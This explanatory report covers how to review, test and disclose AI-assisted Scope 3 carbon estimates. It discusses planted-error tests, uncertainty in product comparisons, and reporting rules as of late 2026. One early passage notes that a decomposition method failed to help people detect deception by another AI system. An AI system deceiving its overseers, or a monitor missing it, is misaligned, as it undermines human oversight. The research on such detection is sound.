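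A reviewer's first estimate is useful even when nobody ever learns the right answer, provided the company saves it. One reviewer began at 5,700 tonnes when the AI system's estimate was 4,900, so at least one of the two was wrong by 400 tonnes or more. The reviewer then moved to 5,300 without any new evidence, which reduced the gap from 800 tonnes to 400. Anyone who saw only the final figures would overestimate how well two independent estimates agreed.

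### Reviewing steps instead of totals

Checking the steps can reveal errors that cancel out in the total. Xu and colleagues tested a version of this in which GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones and passed those it was unsure of to people. Accuracy rose by 10 to 25 percentage points on three sets of questions that divided naturally into parts, but fell by 42 points on a set of advanced science questions. These figures are rough because the sets averaged only about 15 questions. The paper is also inconsistent about whether participants could see the model's answers to the smaller questions.

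The method did not help people detect deception by an AI system. GPT-5-mini split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, none of which addressed whether the other system was behaving suspiciously. A carbon review could fail in the same way if the AI system that made the estimate also chose the steps to check. The reviewer might confirm every listed purchase without asking whether a subsidiary was missing.

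Griffith's interviews also suggest that auditors who verify an estimate's components can lose sight of the whole. Putting auditors in a deliberative frame of mind is a partial remedy. It improved their ability to identify unreasonable estimates in an experiment by Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015), *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*.

Reviewers can check the steps of an estimate without knowing the true total when those steps have known answers. An invoice can show that a purchase was steel, but not whether 0.8 kg per dollar is the right factor for that steel.

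### Planting known errors

The researchers in all these experiments could measure detection because they knew which answers were wrong. Overall accuracy would not have been enough, since a participant who accepted every answer in Recchia and colleagues' second study would have been right 75% of the time and caught none of the errors. For the same reason, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns that a record of approvals and rejections cannot show whether reviewers checked the work carefully or rubber-stamped it.

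A company can test its reviewers by planting errors. Suppose it assigns 20 ledger lines to the wrong sector, using lines whose invoices clearly show the right one, and mixes them in with the rest. If a reviewer catches 12, the detection rate is 60%. If the reviewer also finds 30 real errors, the ledger probably contained about 30 / 0.6 = 50, so about 20 remain. With only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would leave between 7 and 53 real errors undetected.

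The company also has to count how many correct lines the reviewer rejects, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error. It must then restore the original sectors before calculating the total.

This test works even if nobody learns the true emissions, because the person who plants an error knows the original entry. The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Reviewers can spot steel swapped for software more easily than one grade of steel swapped for another, so the planted errors should resemble mistakes that reviewers have found in the past.

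Planted errors can also show whether mistakes reach a reviewer. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used eight configurations of GPT-4o to sort 1,200 British parliamentary questions by topic. A rule that sent low-scoring answers to human review would have flagged 0.9% of answers under one configuration and 41% under another. For 191 questions, all eight configurations agreed on a topic that differed from the one human coders had chosen, so a company that reviewed only disagreements between configurations would have missed them.

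People can only plant errors that they already recognise as wrong. If everyone at the manufacturer believes that the American steel factor suits its Chinese steel, nobody will plant that mistake, and a reviewer could pass the test while missing the largest error in the total.

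## How should an uncheckable figure be reported and used?

A company can sample invoices, test its reviewers and measure a few suppliers, and still not know its true emissions. How much this matters depends on what the figure is used to decide. The manufacturer's estimate of 4,900 tonnes may be accurate enough for choosing where to look for savings but far too rough for setting someone's bonus.

The current Scope 3 standard, as quoted by GHG Protocol, allows higher uncertainty in principle, as long as the data are good enough for the company's goals and for the decisions of its readers. It sets no minimum data quality, so companies judge for themselves what is good enough.

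### Four uses for the same figure

Finding the largest sources requires the least accuracy. The manufacturer's software could rank above its steel parts only if the factors had a combined sixteenfold error. Kommersant's *ИИ ошибается при расчете выбросов* (2026), which summarises reporting by Trellis, concludes that AI estimates are currently more useful for this kind of screening than for a final choice of supplier.

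Tracking progress requires consistency more than accuracy. If a company's emissions estimates are always 30% too low, a real cut of 10% still shows up as 10%. But the estimate also has to change when suppliers change what they do, and a spend-based estimate changes mostly with prices.

Choosing a supplier is harder because the decision depends on the difference between two estimates, and that difference may be much smaller than the error in either.

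Estimates used to set taxes and bonuses need the most accuracy, because money depends on the exact number and the people affected have a reason to influence it. If the manufacturer's purchasing manager got a bonus for cutting estimated emissions by 5%, or 245 tonnes, the 10% discount on steel parts described earlier would earn it, because the discount lowers the estimate by 320 tonnes.

A tax would have a similar flaw. At 50 dollars a tonne, a steel factor of 0.8 kg per dollar means a tax of 4 cents on every dollar spent on steel parts. The manufacturer would pay the same rate however its supplier made the steel, so the tax would give it no reason to buy from a cleaner steelworks.

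### Choosing between two products

Suppose an AI system estimates emissions of 100 kg for one product and 130 kg for another that does the same job. How likely is it that the first product's emissions are really lower?

The answer depends on the size of the errors. In *PCFBench*, the strongest model came within a factor of two of the declared total 77% of the time. Assume that the system does equally well against the true footprints, which is generous because declared totals have errors of their own. Assume also that its errors are unbiased, independent and lognormal, so that the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve. The calculation then has four steps:

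1. In a bell curve, 77% of values lie within 1.20 standard deviations of the centre. A factor of two is 0.69 in natural logarithms, so the standard deviation of one estimate's error, σ, is 0.69 / 1.20, or about 0.58.
2. The gap between the two estimates is ln(130/100), or about 0.26.
3. The gap contains both estimates' errors, so its standard deviation is 0.58 × √2, or about 0.82.
4. The gap is therefore only 0.32 standard deviations wide, and 63% of a bell curve lies below that point.

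The lower estimate belongs to the lower-emitting product with a probability of about 63%. This treats all true values as equally likely beforehand, on the logarithmic scale. The general formula is:

P = Φ( ln(B/A) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))) )

Here A and B are the lower and higher estimates, Φ is the fraction of a bell curve below a given value, and ρ is the fraction of the error variance that the two estimates share. If they share half the variance, the probability rises to about 68%.

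If the products cost the same and work equally well, the buyer should choose the one estimated at 100 kg. In 100 such choices, the buyer would pick the lower-emitting product about 63 times, compared with 50 by choosing at random. But the buyer shouldn't pay much extra for that product or report a saving of 30 kg, because more than a third of these switches would raise emissions. For the buyer to be 90% sure that the 100 kg product emits less, the other product's estimate would have to be about 285 kg if the errors are independent, or 210 kg if half the variance is shared.

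What the buyer already knows about such products also matters. If their true footprints typically vary by only about 20%, a 30% gap between two rough estimates is probably mostly error. If the errors are independent, the probability then falls to about 54%, little better than chance.

An error shared by two estimates cancels when they are compared, although it adds up in a total. Suppose both products are made of steel, and the system uses a steel factor that is 25% too high. If the true footprints are 80 and 104 kg, the system reports 100 and 130 kg. The order and ratio are correct, but the total is 230 kg instead of 184 kg.

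This works only if the same error affects both products. A wrong steel factor would distort a comparison between a steel bracket and an aluminium one. A buyer who gets the two estimates from different vendors also loses much of the benefit, since each vendor may use its own factors and assumptions. Kommersant notes that results for the same product can differ between services. Amazon opened access to its footprinting tool in November 2026, initially for consumer electronics sold in the United States, so buyers will see such conflicts more often.

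### Common rules for product footprints

The Partnership for Carbon Transparency (PACT) tries to make carbon footprints from different companies comparable. It is an initiative of the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, which also co-runs the GHG Protocol. PACT publishes a method for calculating a product's emissions up to the point where it leaves the supplier, and a common digital format that companies' software can use to exchange the results. The format can also include details such as the share of primary data.

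Common rules remove differences that come only from convention. If two suppliers both divide their factories' emissions by weight, a buyer knows that neither product looks cleaner because its maker divided by revenue. But common rules cannot correct a parts list that an AI system got wrong. Kommersant writes that PACT's standards may make the data more comparable, but that purchasing decisions also need accurate calculations, including for individual components.

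A shared format could make weak estimates look stronger, because a guess and a metered result would appear in the same fields. So buyers should read the data-quality information as well as the footprint.

### What should accompany a figure

Readers can judge whether a figure suits their purpose only if the company says how it made it. For the manufacturer's total, a useful disclosure would fit in a few lines:

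| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | 4,900 tonnes; the evidence supports about 4,600 to 5,500 |
| Primary data | None; all emissions are spend-based |
| Method and version | Named dataset, release and price year; American factors for all purchases |
| Role of AI | A named model assigned ledger lines to sectors; a check of 200 randomly chosen dollars found four in the wrong sector |
| Comparison | 5,000 tonnes last year, recalculated with the same factors and the same model |

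The range should come with a note on what it covers. A range for the steel factor, for example, doesn't include the effect of dividing a supplier's emissions by revenue instead of weight. The full provenance record can stay with the company and its auditor.

Describing a figure as "AI-assisted" would be too vague. The model could have sorted invoices, invented the quantities of material, or produced the whole total from a paragraph of text, and a reader would want to treat the figure very differently in each case.

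The share of primary data is useful but easy to overrate. GHG Protocol warns that the type of data does not by itself indicate quality or accuracy. Even a supplier's own figure may cover the wrong products and swing widely from year to year.

Restating past figures matters most when a company improves its method. Suppose the manufacturer replaces its American factors with country-specific ones, and its estimate for this year rises by 51%, to about 7,400 tonnes. Emissions then appear to have risen by almost half from last year's 5,000 tonnes. If the new factors raise last year's figure by the same percentage, restating it restores the original 2% fall. In Trellis' *Why switching to a better supply-chain model* (2026), Yohanna Maldonado of Watershed advises companies to switch models before they set targets, and says that those with targets will probably need to restate past figures.

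### What the rules require in late 2026

Four sets of rules matter most for large companies. IFRS S2 is the climate standard of the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes rules for reporting to investors. ESRS E1 is the European Union's climate reporting standard. SB 253 is a California law that covers companies that do business in the state and have more than a billion dollars in annual revenue. All three rely on the fourth, the GHG Protocol, which is revising its standards.

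| Rules | Status | What must accompany a Scope 3 figure |
|---|---|---|
| IFRS S2 | Applies where a jurisdiction adopts it; allows companies to omit Scope 3 in their first year | The extent of primary and of verified data; a companion standard, IFRS S1, covers significant uncertainties and revised past figures |
| ESRS E1 | EU law since 2023; under revision | In the 2023 version, the percentage based on primary data; general standards cover the accuracy of value-chain estimates |
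| SB 253 | Scope 3 reports due from 2027 | Follows the GHG Protocol; allows industry averages and proxy data |
| GHG Protocol, current | In use since 2011 | Data sources, methods and assumptions, a description of data quality, and the percentage based on partners' data |
| GHG Protocol, draft | Not in force | Tonnes by type of data; whether a third party verified the figures |

None of them requires a numerical range around the total, so a company can comply with all of them and still leave readers to guess whether 4,900 tonnes means 4,800 to 5,000 or 3,000 to 7,000.

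These rules are still changing. Tincello, in *AI Eases Climate Reporting, but Human Oversight Remains*, reports that 35 jurisdictions had agreed by July 2026 to adopt the ISSB's standards, some on a voluntary basis, and that 11 more planned to. In December 2025, EU legislators agreed to limit sustainability reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. The body that drafts the European standards delivered a simplified version the same month, so companies need to check which version applies to their financial year. California's Air Resources Board was still developing the reporting programme in July 2026, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026).

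Under the same plan, the GHG Protocol is due to consult the public on its draft in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the final version at the end of 2028. The timetable has slipped, mainly because the GHG Protocol is now writing the standard jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members also have to approve it. The new version won't automatically apply everywhere, because IFRS S2 refers to the 2004 edition of the Corporate Standard and the ISSB would have to amend that reference.

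The draft's most useful change for readers is the split by type of data. Under one of the two options in the GHG Protocol update, a company would sort its emissions into "measured or specific", "other", "spend-based" and "unclassified". The manufacturer's 4,900 tonnes would all be spend-based. If it calculated the steel's emissions from 1,600 tonnes of metal and a published average factor, the steel's 3,200 tonnes would move to "other". To report them as "measured or specific", the manufacturer would need specific data on both the quantity of steel and the emissions per kilogram.

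Under this scheme, if a language model invented the weight of the steel and the company multiplied it by the same published factor, the result would apparently also count as "other". The company could then shrink its spend-based share without learning anything about its purchases. The update's list of key revisions doesn't mention AI, although the existing duty to describe methods and assumptions arguably covers it. A simple improvement would be to make companies report model-generated quantities separately.

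Companies can also avoid sorting their emissions by using the "unclassified" tier, which is open to those "unable or unwilling" to do so. The working group included it to make the rule feasible, and 80% of the members who voted supported the split. The second option may drop the tier. The proposed verification labels are also unsettled. The explanation says that companies without verification need not disclose that fact, but the draft text tells companies to choose between "verified", "partially verified" and "not verified".

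Companies would also have to report at least 95% of their required Scope 3 emissions, and could use any calculation method to show that their exclusions are small enough. The manufacturer could therefore leave out its software and services, which make up 200 of its 4,900 tonnes, or 4.1%. But if the true figure for these purchases were 400 tonnes, the excluded share would be 7.8%, which is above the 5% limit. A company could therefore use a rough estimate to exclude emissions that exceed the limit, and would then have no need to estimate them better.

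### The COP31 initiative on AI and climate information

International guidance on AI and climate information exists, but it has a different purpose. On 13 November 2026, at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, the Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change, which the United Nations, UNESCO and Brazil chair, published its Priorities for Action. In Global Issues' *COP31* (2026), UN adviser Charlotte Scaddan describes the question as whether people can rely on "what they're told by AI and about it".

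Under the priorities, AI companies should assess how their systems affect the integrity of climate information and publish the findings. They should also disclose their energy use and carbon, water and land footprints. Governments should include information integrity in their AI strategies and climate plans. According to IANS's *COP31* (2026), Germany committed €2 million to a related fund for research, communication and public awareness. By then, 29 countries and the European Union had signed the Belém Declaration, an earlier agreement on climate information.

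The guidance mainly covers what the public sees, such as AI-generated images that spread faster than official warnings during a disaster. It does not set rules for corporate carbon accounts, but the energy data it requests could help companies that buy AI services replace some of the guesses in their estimates.

### Incentives in choosing a method

Even a company that follows the rules usually has several acceptable methods, and some give lower emissions estimates than others. Switching from a single-region model to a multiregional one typically raises an importer's estimate, so a company with a public emissions target has a reason to delay the switch.

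Maldonado gives the more innocent explanation in Trellis that single-region models have been free and easy to get. The two explanations will be easier to tell apart once Cornerstone's multiregional model is free, because companies that import a lot of steel will then have a weaker excuse to keep using the American factors.

Mixing methods can do more damage than keeping an old one. In the earlier example of ten suppliers with equal sales, nine emit 20 tonnes each and the tenth emits 820. The average factor assigns 100 tonnes to each, so the total of 1,000 is right. If the buyer may use either the average or the supplier's own data, and always picks the lower, it reports 20 tonnes for each of the nine clean suppliers and 100 for the dirty one, or 280 tonnes in all. That total is 72% too low, even though every number has a respectable source and 90% of the suppliers provided primary data.

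This can happen without anyone cheating, because clean suppliers are happy to send their data, while the dirty one may not answer. A tax that used the average for any supplier without verified data would create the same bias and give the dirty supplier a reason to withhold its data. Regulators can reduce the problem by setting the default well above the average. In voluntary reporting, a company can decide in advance which suppliers' data it will use, such as all those it spends more than a set amount on, and disclose how many didn't reply.

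A company can also benefit from a high baseline. If it sets the baseline using averages that overstate its suppliers' emissions and later switches to the suppliers' own data, its reported total falls without any real reduction. Restating the baseline removes this gain, so auditors should check for missing restatements whether a change of method raises or lowers the total.

The people who write the methods have interests too. Companies and consultants sit on the GHG Protocol's Scope 3 working group alongside governments, universities and charities. Their practical knowledge is useful, but some of them will be subject to the resulting methods or sell services based on them. In October 2026 a coalition of civil society groups published principles for corporate standards that include balanced participation, transparent decisions and safeguards against conflicts of interest, according to the World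 Resources Institute's (WRI) *STATEMENT* (2026). WRI welcomed the principles and helps to run the GHG Protocol, which will be an early test of them.

### Should companies publish rough Scope 3 figures at all?

The argument against publication is that readers will use the figures to make comparisons that the figures cannot support. *Why corporate definitions of Scope 3 emissions differ* (2026), an op-ed by Dan Parks in Sustainability Online, argues that companies have so much discretion over which categories to count that totals from similar businesses may not be comparable, which puts investors at risk. If a competitor with identical purchases left out freight and software, it would report 4,100 tonnes against the manufacturer's 4,900 and look 16% cleaner, putting the manufacturer at a disadvantage for being more thorough.

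Caveats also tend to disappear when others copy a number. The estimates in *Eco-Amazon* ended up in datasets next to real prices, and a spend-based total can easily end up in an investor's model the same way. Such a total also gives almost no indication of whether the company's suppliers are cleaner than average.

The first argument for publishing highly uncertain figures is that a report without them could omit the largest sources of emissions. A ban on such figures would probably remove the steel parts from the manufacturer's report first, because they contribute the most uncertainty. That would leave 1,700 tonnes, a more precise number that omits the largest source. In practice, the gap could be much larger. Tincello cites EcoVadis's finding that upstream emissions averaged 27 times companies' operational emissions. The ratio may vary widely between industries, but so few companies have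 primary data that a ban on estimates would leave most of them with little to report.

Publication also allows outsiders to find mistakes. Gurney's team could not have shown that Climate TRACE's city figures were far off if Climate TRACE had not published them. If companies kept their rough estimates private, they could still use them to make decisions, and nobody else could object.

The arguments for publication seem stronger, provided that companies publish the parts as well as the total. Most of the harm comes from ranking companies by a single number. With a breakdown, an investor can see that the competitor left out freight and software, add them or exclude them from both totals, and find that the two footprints are the same.
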